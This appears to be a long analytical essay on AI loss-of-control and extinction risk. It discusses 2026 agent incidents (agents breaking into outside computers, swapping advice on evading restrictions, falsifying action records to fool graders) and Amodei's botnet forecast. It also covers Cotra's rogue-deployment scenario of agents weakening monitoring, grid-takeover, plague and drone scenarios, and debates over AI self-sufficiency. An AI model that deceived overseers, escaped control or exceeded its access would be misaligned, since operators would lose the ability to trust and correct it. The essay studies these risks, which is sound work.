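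Agents have also left material on computers that their developer does not own. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems wrote some 18,000 posts, trading answers and advice on getting around restrictions. Researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used in a similar way. OpenAI can wipe a message board on its own network, but to remove posts from someone else's website, it has to find them and ask the site's owner to delete them.

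Other companies' models misbehave too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents that Anthropic disclosed in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

### What current systems still lack

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February before all but the earliest of these cases, judged that current systems could not bring about a loss of control. The summer's cases did not disprove that judgment. The Medicare agent did not stay, and OpenAI regained control of the Hugging Face agents by stopping a test.

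Some of the abilities that they found lacking, including long-term planning and concealment, have since appeared in part. The agents on the message board kept up a complicated joint project for five days. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false records of an agent's actions, all on a small scale and, as far as the investigators could tell, aimed at the automatic grader. It is hard to say whether the agents could have hidden from people who were watching closely, because OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running. The agents did break into real organisations' computers, but none of those computers is known to have run machinery.

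There is the least evidence on whether agents could avoid being switched off. OpenAI describes no resistance when it stopped the runs, and nothing suggests that any agent had prepared for a shutdown. But OpenAI now writes that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It does not define the phrase, so this does not quite contradict the February judgement, but it is a clear change of tone from a company with good reason to play down the risk.

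### Amodei's botnet forecast

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, partly out of worry that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the figure to rise as AI grew more powerful. The forecast is compatible with the Safety Report's judgement of the systems of early 2026, but it requires agents to gain the ability to survive removal very soon, and no agent has yet shown that ability.

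Security experts cited in the Axios article *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) were divided. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Amodei had indeed given few specifics. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought that taking over the whole internet would be expensive and close to impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

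If taking over means holding most of the world's computers for a long time, Dhamani is probably right, because every network has its own administrators, who would keep cleaning and disconnecting machines. If it means causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a swarm would not need the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software suppliers, and that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage. The internet's variety offers less protection when much of it depends on the same suppliers.

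Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that an AI swarm's need for models and chips is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." A traditional botnet is cheap to run because the hijacked devices do the work. If an AI swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off. If it uses an open model, the attackers have to pay for the computing.

The strongest objection is that the swarm could not operate without chips to run its models. But hijacked devices do not each need their own model, which weakens the objection. A few hundred agents could direct millions of infected cameras and routers, much as human criminals do, so the chips might cost fairly little. However, defenders would then have only a few hundred agents to find.

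A swarm could also avoid the bill by continuing to run on the machines of the company that built it, without the company's knowledge. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, calls this a "rogue deployment" and, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks that agents will probably be capable of it by about the end of February 2027. The agents might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As staff handed over more of their work, the swarm could come to control the company and the development of its later models. It might also be able to seize power over governments and armed forces if they depended on those models by then.

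Cotra judged the summer's incident to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the simple cheating of six months before. The comparison is based on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived. It does not count the remaining steps, which look harder. The agents would have to stay hidden for months from people now looking for them, while the company kept giving them chips and responsibility.

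The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Staff missed or misread the warnings for weeks, the kind of lapse that Cotra's scenario depends on. Afterwards the company quarantined the model most responsible, paused some of its training and extended its monitoring to the kinds of tests that had gone wrong. But these agents were hardly trying to fool people, and Cotra would reply that the next group may cover its tracks better, so that nobody gets a second warning.

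### From a captured network to human deaths

Suppose that Amodei's botnet arrives and that nobody can get rid of it. It could kill people by taking away services that keep them alive. Doctors would lose access to records and test results, ambulances would go to the wrong places, and pharmacies would run out of medicines that they could no longer order. (Attacks on the power grid would do more harm and raise separate questions.)

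Ordinary cybercrime gives some idea of the possible harm. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. A botnet that struck every hospital at once would be far deadlier than the same number of separate attacks, because patients could not go elsewhere for treatment. If payments and deliveries also failed, thousands or even millions of people could conceivably die.

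But the death rate would probably fall as people adapted. Hospitals can return to paper, as some have done for weeks after cyberattacks, and governments can ration food and fuel. An organisation that cannot clean its machines can disconnect them and build a separate network from new ones. All this would be very expensive, and the economy might shrink for years, but billions of people would still be alive and working against the botnet.

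The botnet's own needs also limit the damage. Its chips, money and messages depend on the internet, which depends on people to repair cables, run power stations and replace broken machines. An agent that wanted to survive would have good reason to keep the network working and to avoid provoking people into switching the agent off. It could destroy everything without defeating its own aims only if it had power and machines of its own that needed no human labour, or if it did not care about surviving.

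To cause human extinction, agents that had captured the internet would also need a motive, or enough indifference, and a way to kill people who were nowhere near a computer. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's communications agency, estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people do not use the internet. Many of them eat imported grain and would suffer if shipping stopped, but a botnet could not reach them directly. The killing would also have to continue until nobody was left, even though the survivors would by then know what they were facing.

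A captured network would give AI agents money to hire people who did not know whom they were working for, and secrets with which to blackmail others. It might also give them access to the computers of laboratories, factories and armed forces. The agents would still need a physical means of killing people who disconnected the computers.

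## Loss of control over physical systems, and the need for human labour

Software controls much of the machinery that people depend on. Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants use industrial control systems, which are networks of small computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps and switches. An AI agent that broke into one of these systems could send the same commands as the staff.

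In December 2015, human hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Crews can restore power this way only where the equipment still has manual controls and someone still knows how to use them.

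Cars, drones and robots have onboard computers, so an agent might reach a whole fleet at once through a malicious software update. But drivers can leave their cars at home, and most armed drones need somebody to load and recharge them. Weapons might do more harm by starting a fight between people. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, describe such a case in *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), which Stix and colleagues quote. In their scenario, an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that only jam signals. China responds, and skirmishes become common as the two sides' systems misinterpret each other.

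An agent can also get people to act for it without any special equipment. OpenAI's agent Operator, told only to find the cheapest option, once bought the goods without asking. In a scenario that Stix and colleagues took from the AI literature, an AI system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve its changes to a program, and those who try to stop it find their bank accounts empty. In another, an AI system helps terrorist groups make biological weapons. Hired helpers need not know whom they are working for, but they can become suspicious, talk to one another or go to the police. A plan that needs thousands of them is therefore hard to keep secret.

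What an AI agent can control also depends on the access people have given it. Stix and colleagues advise operators to give an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and to consider keeping it out of some critical systems altogether. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes an exercise in which players acting as senior American security officials had to recommend a response to AI controlling robots, drones, and water and power systems. Because the exercise assumes that AI has this control, planners can learn more from it about governments' readiness than about how likely such a situation is.

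### The blackout scenario

In Kalra and Boudreaux's blackout scenario, American utilities voluntarily hand much of the control of the grid to increasingly powerful AI systems, which turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. Utilities have ordinary commercial reasons to start handing over control. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* points out that getting more out of existing lines and plants costs less than building new ones and is the fastest way to meet growing demand.

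The systems learn to balance supply and demand by cutting people off. As the gains shrink, they make the blackouts longer and more frequent. Frightened customers buy batteries, and charging these adds to demand, so the systems take over power plants and slow battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. They treat military bases as inefficient users of electricity, and China, alarmed by the disruption, threatens to intervene. Governments finally remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services get worse and unrest grows.

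The danger comes from a badly chosen target and from operators who can no longer overrule the machines. None of these systems has the goal of hurting anyone. The story is a sketch, published in a newsletter that Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe as an experiment in sharing hypotheses to complement RAND's formal research.

Stix and colleagues supplied the numbers for their $2.26 trillion cost estimate. They assumed that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU would go unmet for three months, and priced each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, a range for outages of 8 to 16 hours:

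- Low estimate: 82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion
- High estimate: 246 million megawatt-hours × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The published figure is the average of the two. It covers only the undelivered electricity and leaves out the confrontation with China and the years of distrust that might follow.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion in damage. That is some 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. If a tenth of the roughly 790 million people in the United States and the EU had no power for 13 weeks, the disruption would be about ten times larger than in GovAI's estimate. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to its attack and thought that the main constraint was operational. That constraint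 would be much weaker for an AI system that already ran the grid, so the handover of control is the most important step in Kalra and Boudreaux's story.

The extract in Stix and colleagues' study describes panic and failing infrastructure but gives no death toll. In *Lights Out* (2012), Anderson and Bell estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where some eight million people lost power for about a day. At the same rate, a three-month blackout for 79 million people would kill about 80,000, though this is a very rough guess. The true number could be much higher if water and hospitals failed too, or lower if the authorities rotated the cuts and protected hospitals. Even 800,000 deaths, ten times the estimate, would be about one in every 10,000 people on Earth.

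Recovery would depend on what the AI systems had broken. Engineers can reclose an open breaker in minutes once they have access to it, but replacing a burnt-out transformer takes much longer. The Atlantic Council's *Is grid resilience possible in the hyperscale era?* puts the average wait for a new one at over a year and says that 55% of American transformers are near the end of their lives. Most of the equipment should survive in this scenario, because the AI systems are trying to balance the grid and have no reason to damage it. An attacker trying to cause a long blackout would target the transformers.

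### Deaths so far

People have already died in incidents involving AI. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal cases and sorted them into five groups. The largest group, robots, has over 50 incidents, but that number is misleading because many of the machines had no AI. Industrial robots usually follow fixed programs, and surgeons steer surgical robots themselves.

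Well over 30 of the incidents are fatal crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, and it is often unclear whether Autopilot was on. About 15 involve military robots or other military uses of AI. In almost all of these, a person made the decision to attack, with possible exceptions in Libya and Ukraine.

In the other groups, software affected people through what it told them or decided about them. Drivers died after following directions from navigation apps. Police killed a teenager in a raid that involved a gunfire-detection system. Two people died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, and those conversations may have contributed. A man tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot encouraged him.

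Tuovinen calls the findings tentative. One researcher classified the cases, the databases rely heavily on news reports and public submissions, and AI's role in several deaths is uncertain. The survey also predates the agent incidents of 2026, though nobody is known to have died in those. None of the cases Tuovinen describes involves an AI system that escaped its operators and went on to kill. They do show that a program with no body can contribute to a death, which counts against the idea that an AI confined to a data centre can't hurt people. But these were separate accidents and failures, and no system was trying to go on killing.

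### Why an AI system would need people alive

An AI system that could kill a great many people would still, like Amodei's botnet, depend on human labour, above all to power, cool and repair its chips. If it killed everyone before it could replace that labour, it would soon shut down and fail to achieve any further goals.

If everyone died tonight, data centres would keep running at first. Then coal would stop arriving at power stations, faults would trip power lines with nobody to restore them, and the grid would break up. Backup generators usually have enough diesel for one to a few days. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that most AI chips are in giant data centres that use entire power plants' worth of electricity. These data centres would shut down.

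A few copies of a model might last longer, running for years on solar power in a sunny place. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which one or two hundred solar panels and a large battery could supply. But the copies could not build more chips or replace the battery, so each breakdown would leave them with less working hardware.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls the missing ability self-sufficiency. Cotra debates it with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and robots for years, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* By Cotra's definition, AI systems are self-sufficient when they have factories, mines and robots that let them keep increasing their own numbers with no human labour, physical or mental. Such systems would carry on even if a plague killed every human. Cotra thinks AI would need this ability to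 drive humanity extinct.

An AI system's dependence on human labour makes deliberate extinction a poor plan for most purposes, but it restrains only a system that aims to keep running and understands what that requires. A system whose only goal was a result next week, or that overestimated how well its robots could replace human workers, might kill everyone and then stop running. A system might also cause extinction by mistake, for example by releasing a pathogen without foreseeing how far it would spread.

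### Replacing one chip

To be self-sufficient, AI agents would have to replace their own chips when they fail. A robot could probably learn to swap a failed chip for a new one, as technicians do now, but getting the new chip is much harder.

Miners dig up quartz, furnaces turn it into silicon, and chemical plants remove almost all the impurities. Another factory grows the silicon into a large crystal and slices it into wafers. The wafers go to a chip factory, most likely one of TSMC's in Taiwan, where machines build up the circuits in many hundreds of steps over several months. The machines that print the finest patterns come from one Dutch company, ASML, which gets the mirrors for them from Zeiss in Germany. Other factories, many of them in South Korea, make the memory that sits beside the processor. All these factories need power, very clean water, special chemicals and spare parts, each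 of which has its own suppliers.

Lee doubts that machines and manuals would be enough to keep chip production going. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the equipment and textbooks behind, Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning, and much of this knowledge isn't written down.

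Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more general systems will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer is convincing for the fabs themselves, since chipmakers are already struggling to meet demand, but weaker for a firm that makes one obscure valve, where automation might save only a few salaries. When Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised this problem, Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would handle such jobs, much as general language models picked up many kinds of office work at once.

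An AI system would not need the whole supply chain at first, because chips last for a while. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues at Meta, records about 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. Even if every fault was permanent, that is a loss of about 9% of the chips a year. At that rate, more than half would still work after seven years. A system that could keep the power on and had plenty of spares would therefore have years to learn to make chips. It would need electricity and routine repairs sooner, and these require a great deal of manual labour.

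### Robots' brains and bodies

Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects the problem is mainly their software, as with self-driving cars, and expects AI progress to fix it. Lee thinks the hardware falls short as well. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

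The software that controls robots is improving. In the debate, Cotra points to an advance in general-purpose robotics at Google DeepMind, with videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. If such work stagnated over the next few years, Cotra would expect it to take longer before robots could make AI self-sufficient.

Robots would need to be far more reliable to keep a power station running than to make a demonstration video. If a repair had 20 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and one failed step ruined the whole job, a robot would complete only 44% of repairs. A robot that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do far better. But making robots smarter would not settle Lee's worry about how long their bodies last and how much they cost to fix.

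The number of robots is another constraint. Cotra puts current production at perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. If output doubled every year from there, the total would pass 10 million after ten years and 100 million after 14, assuming that none wore out. If it tripled every year, the total would be close to 100 million after nine. Specialised machines would do much of the work, so the number of humanoids needed might be well below the number of workers replaced. But Lee expects specialised machines to prolong the need for people, because it is often cheaper to buy a simple robot that does 95% to 99% of a job and hire somebody for the rest.

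### When self-sufficiency might come

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) called the milestone plausible within 5 to 10 years. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said it was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee is cautious because he has seen promising machines spread slowly. Six years after he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, the company behind them was much bigger but the robots still weren't everywhere, even though they had needed no obvious breakthrough. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Building factories and getting regulatory approval both take time.

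These are good precedents for products that people design and sell at human speed, but they are less useful if AI systems do most of the engineering. Lee's figure for the next 20 years seems to allow too little for that possibility. Cotra also thinks that superintelligent systems might skip humanoids by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects that it would take decades. Cotra's ten-year timeline would require simultaneous progress in AI, robot production and many ordinary industries, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest.

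### Waiting, or keeping some people at work

Even if Lee is right about the date, AI's dependence on human labour protects people only until machines can replace them. An AI system could cooperate while companies built the robots for ordinary commercial reasons, then act once it no longer needed people. It would not have to sabotage or steal anything in the meantime, so its overseers might have little to notice.

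Waiting has risks for the system too. Its developer might retrain it, discover its plans or replace it with a model that has different aims. A system that expected to be switched off within a year could not wait ten years for robots to replace human workers. If it acted early, it would still depend on people when it seized power, which would give it a strong reason to keep many of them alive.

It is unclear how many workers AI systems need. Cotra guesses that today's systems need the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Since 80 million people is only 1% of humanity, AI's dependence on human labour is a much better argument against extinction than against mass death. Still, an AI ruler might find it hard to keep only the people it needs. Workers need food, medicine and people to raise the next generation, and they are scattered across the world. As Lee says, if a resource comes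 from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

The number of people AI systems needed would fall as machines improved. Cotra asked whether an AI population might eventually need only about a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions while robots did the rest. Lee thinks such a society would still need tens of millions of people, but could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He hopes people would not accept it. They could strike or sabotage the power supply, and those threats would be effective as long as the system needed them as workers. This period corresponds to the middle range of capability in which Bales expects AI systems to have a motive to dominate people. Cotra notes that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

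Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count how many people it needs and track that number over time. This would be more useful than an estimated date for complete self-sufficiency, because it would give governments some warning. Governments could slow the decline in the number of people needed, for instance by requiring human staff and manual controls in power stations, though competitors with fully automatic plants might undercut those stations.

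Self-sufficiency alone would not give AI systems the power to defeat anyone. A barely self-sufficient population of machines might consist of a few fabs, mines and power stations that an army could bomb. In another essay, Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage, when people would be worse than useless for any physical goal and every country would rely on an entirely automated military. AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to. Between the two stages, AI systems could survive human extinction but might still be unable to cause it.

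## What killing every human would require

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. Success meant the death of the whole species, so a war that killed seven billion people and ended industrial civilisation would have counted as a failed attempt.

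In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how the project team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats that people often call existential.

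*Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Even a tiny fraction of eight billion is a lot of people. Humans are also widely dispersed, and disasters are rarely equally bad everywhere. A collapse of trade that starves a large city might do little harm to a fishing village that feeds itself. People also adapt to threats, for example by closing harbours, storing grain and staying away from strangers when they see a plague coming.

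The review also cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. Although this is good evidence about asteroids, it is much weaker evidence about an opponent that could look for survivors and try again.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered governments giving AI a part in launch decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI taking control of the weapons without permission. They thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) would probably leave some people alive. One estimate in the review is that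 a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, largely through famine, and leave close to three billion alive. Other modellers expect less smoke and a milder winter.

The RAND team was more worried about disease. Vermeer writes that a pathogen attack could probably be made to kill almost everyone it reached, and that the main difficulty would be reaching everyone. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The AI would then have to find and kill them some other way while the people who ran its power stations were dying. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the team as saying that it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

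Experts also disagree about engineered diseases. According to the review, Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged the chance that a biological weapon would be the main cause of human extinction to be "extremely low", while Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century. The estimates differ partly because some people could survive an existential catastrophe.

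The team thought that people could escape ordinary global warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and an actor who released enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. AI's role is less clear in this scenario than in the others. The team said they did not know how AI would be instrumental, and the actor would have to manufacture the gases on a large scale without anyone realising what they were for.

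In each scenario, the AI would need the same four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan;
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers, which Cotra calls self-sufficiency.

The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. The fourth looks furthest away, whereas the agents of 2026 already show some ability to deceive. The objective could come from a person instead of the AI. An October 2026 study in *The Lancet* named the malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though it judged the likelihood of both to be low, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

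Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it one day. The claim about accidents is convincing for the three methods the team studied, but the team did not examine the case of an AI that changed the planet for some industrial purpose and killed people as a side effect.

Their hypothesis is also very easy to defend. If three researchers can't describe a scenario in which extinction is certain, that is some evidence that there is no easy way to cause it today, but weaker evidence about what a more capable planner might find. They also made the task harder than it has to be by looking for a single method that would cause extinction on its own. They acknowledge that a real attacker might combine methods, in which case no single one would have to kill nearly everybody.

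### How many survivors would be enough

Vermeer's example is a pathogen that kills 99.99% of the people on Earth:

survivors = 8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

That is about the population of a medium-sized city. Each additional nine in the percentage divides the number of survivors by ten:

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
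| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |
| 99.99999999% | Fewer than one |

Vermeer thinks humanity could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. An attack would have to kill all but one person in every two million to leave only 4,000 alive.

Nobody knows the minimum number of survivors humanity would need to last, but a few thousand is close to biologists' estimates for other species. A minimum viable population is the smallest one that would probably last for a long time despite inbreeding, bad years and bad luck. In *Minimum viable population size* (2007), Traill, Bradshaw and Brook pooled published estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200. The number varies enormously between species, and people can plan for a bad winter in ways that most animals cannot.

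Much smaller groups of people have sometimes grown. In 1790, fewer than 30 people settled on Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific. They were mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and Polynesians, some of whom the mutineers had taken by force. By 1800 violence and illness had left only one of the men alive, but by 1856 the island had more than 190 inhabitants. Pitcairn shows that a tiny group can multiply quickly, but not that it would last for thousands of years. The islanders also had fertile land, occasional newcomers and visiting ships.

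Who survives and where also matters. If a disease spared 800,000 people at random, a town of 10,000 would be left with one inhabitant and a city of a million with 100. Many of these people would be alone and would not know how to grow food. They could live on tinned food for a while and look for one another, but some would die before they found a group. If the 800,000 were instead the whole populations of remote islands, they would still have their families, boats and fields. The RAND team expects survivors of this second kind after a pandemic, because their isolation would have saved them.

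Having enough people to recover does not guarantee recovery. The RAND report warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and extinction might follow long after the original attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats the preservation of "recovery capacity" as one factor in how severe an AI catastrophe would be. Seed stores, hand tools and people who can farm without fuel would all add to that capacity. But humans lived without electricity or cities for nearly all of their history, in numbers far below today's, so a few thousand survivors with good land would have a reasonable chance if nothing was hunting them.

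### Marcus's objection

Marcus makes a broader objection than RAND does. He argues that even if machines wanted to take over the world, were superintelligent (as he presumes they eventually will be), and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction address this with any sophistication. He thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, even though they are in effect predicting one.

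Josh Marshall writes in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that most of the AI insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect the extinction event to come from. This is a fair reason to give their opinions on biology or warfare less weight than their opinions on AI, but not a reason to think they are wrong.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains an example of the gap that Marcus complains about. Its diagram of a sudden loss of control has just three stages: a superintelligent AI, its creation of bioweapons and drones, and human extinction. Nearly all the difficulties that the RAND team identified lie between the second and third. The paper notes that people who discuss this risk tend to produce few concrete scenarios because they concentrate on preventing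 superintelligence or aligning it. That is a sensible priority for preventing an accident, but anyone estimating the probability of extinction needs the missing steps, or at least a reason to think that they don't matter.

### The story of Sable

Marcus considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) the best attempt so far to supply those steps. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, one of the book's premises is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The middle of the book tells a story of how this might happen.

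In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which develops aims Galvanic did not intend and hides them. Sable copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money and finds people to work for it. It then spreads an engineered disease that causes cancer. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* notes that the first targets are AI researchers.

Some people survive the plague, and Sable still needs them. The survivors rely on AI for treatments, so they give it more computing power, and machines take over the work of those who have died. The last humans die only after Sable has made itself far more intelligent, as it uses the Earth's resources for its own purposes.

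Marcus calls the book's account of extinction "weak" and "unconvincing". The criticism seems fairest for the ending, which depends on technologies that nobody has built and the book can only outline. But the story deals with two of the main obstacles RAND identifies. Sable does not wipe out the workers it depends on until it can replace them, and the plague does not have to reach every village because the survivors die later by other means.

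The opening of the story also looks less far-fetched than it did in 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien point to the agent incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Those incidents are evidence about escape and cooperation, but they show very little about whether an AI could kill eight billion people. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

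### Means that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable as one example of how things could go. They would not expect a real superintelligence to follow their plot, because it would think of something better. They compare this to chess, where an ordinary player can be sure of losing to the best program without knowing which moves it will make, and anyone who could predict those moves would play as well as the program. They argue that we should therefore not be reassured by our inability to name the weapon a superintelligence would use.

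In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues at MIRI also expect AI to become far more capable than people. They give the example of the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI passes human ability in science and strategy that quickly, people may have little time to study an opponent only slightly better than they are.

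RAND's list of three threats may not be complete. A similar list from 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards a kind of synthetic bacterium that did not yet exist, because they concluded it could pose a risk of "unprecedented scope and scale". If human scientists can still discover new dangers of that size, a far more capable AI presumably could too.

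The chess comparison works less well for extinction. A chess program wins by checkmate, often while its opponent still has many pieces on the board. Its skill makes checkmate likely but gives no reason to expect it to capture every pawn, which would take extra moves and serve no purpose. Similarly, superior intelligence is a reason to expect an AI to win a struggle for power. Whether it would then kill people in remote valleys who could no longer threaten it depends on its goals.

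Intelligence also doesn't remove physical limits. It can't make a factory appear overnight, and a strong chess program will still lose if it starts with too few pieces. An AI that depended on human workers and had to act next month would be in a much worse position than one with its own industry and decades to prepare. Marcus's objection seems to establish no more than this. Nobody has shown that an AI could kill everyone from a weak starting position, and the burden of proof lies with those who say it could, but the case is different for an AI that has already defeated humanity.

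### When there is no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, complained in a reply to RAND that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods. Its main criticism was that the researchers had measured the wrong thing, because those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. Instead, it argued, they show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless.

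The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million. The Netherlands then surrendered. RAND's hypothetical pathogen, by comparison, kills 99.99% of people. The Observatory argues that once an AI is in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

If that is right, most of the obstacles RAND found become much smaller. An AI that nobody can resist has less need to hide its actions. It already controls the physical systems, and it can finish building robots to replace its human workers before it harms any of them. Communities that would survive a sudden plague by closing their borders could not stay hidden for centuries from a ruler with satellites and drones. A long period of control helps to supply all of RAND's four requirements except the objective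 of causing extinction.

The arithmetic changes as well. A single attack has to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 8,000 people. If an AI could instead keep attacking, and each attack killed 99% of those still alive, the numbers would fall like this:

8 billion → 80 million → 800,000 → 8,000 → 80 → fewer than 1

Five attacks would be enough to kill everyone, though in practice the later ones would be harder because those who survived the first would tend to be the best hidden. An AI with permanent control could cause extinction without any attacks by preventing enough births. If the population shrank by 1% a year, eight billion people would fall to one in about 2,300 years. At 5% a year, it would take about 450 years.

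In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI takes power before it kills people. It waits until people think they have solved alignment, then presides over a boom in which poverty ends and most diseases become curable. After covering much of the land with factories and solar panels, it kills nearly everybody with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the people left in bunkers and submarines. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario as an example of the doomsday forecasts he doubts. Although he finds it incredible, it does offer an answer to RAND's question about the survivors, since the AI has the drones to hunt them down because it took power first.

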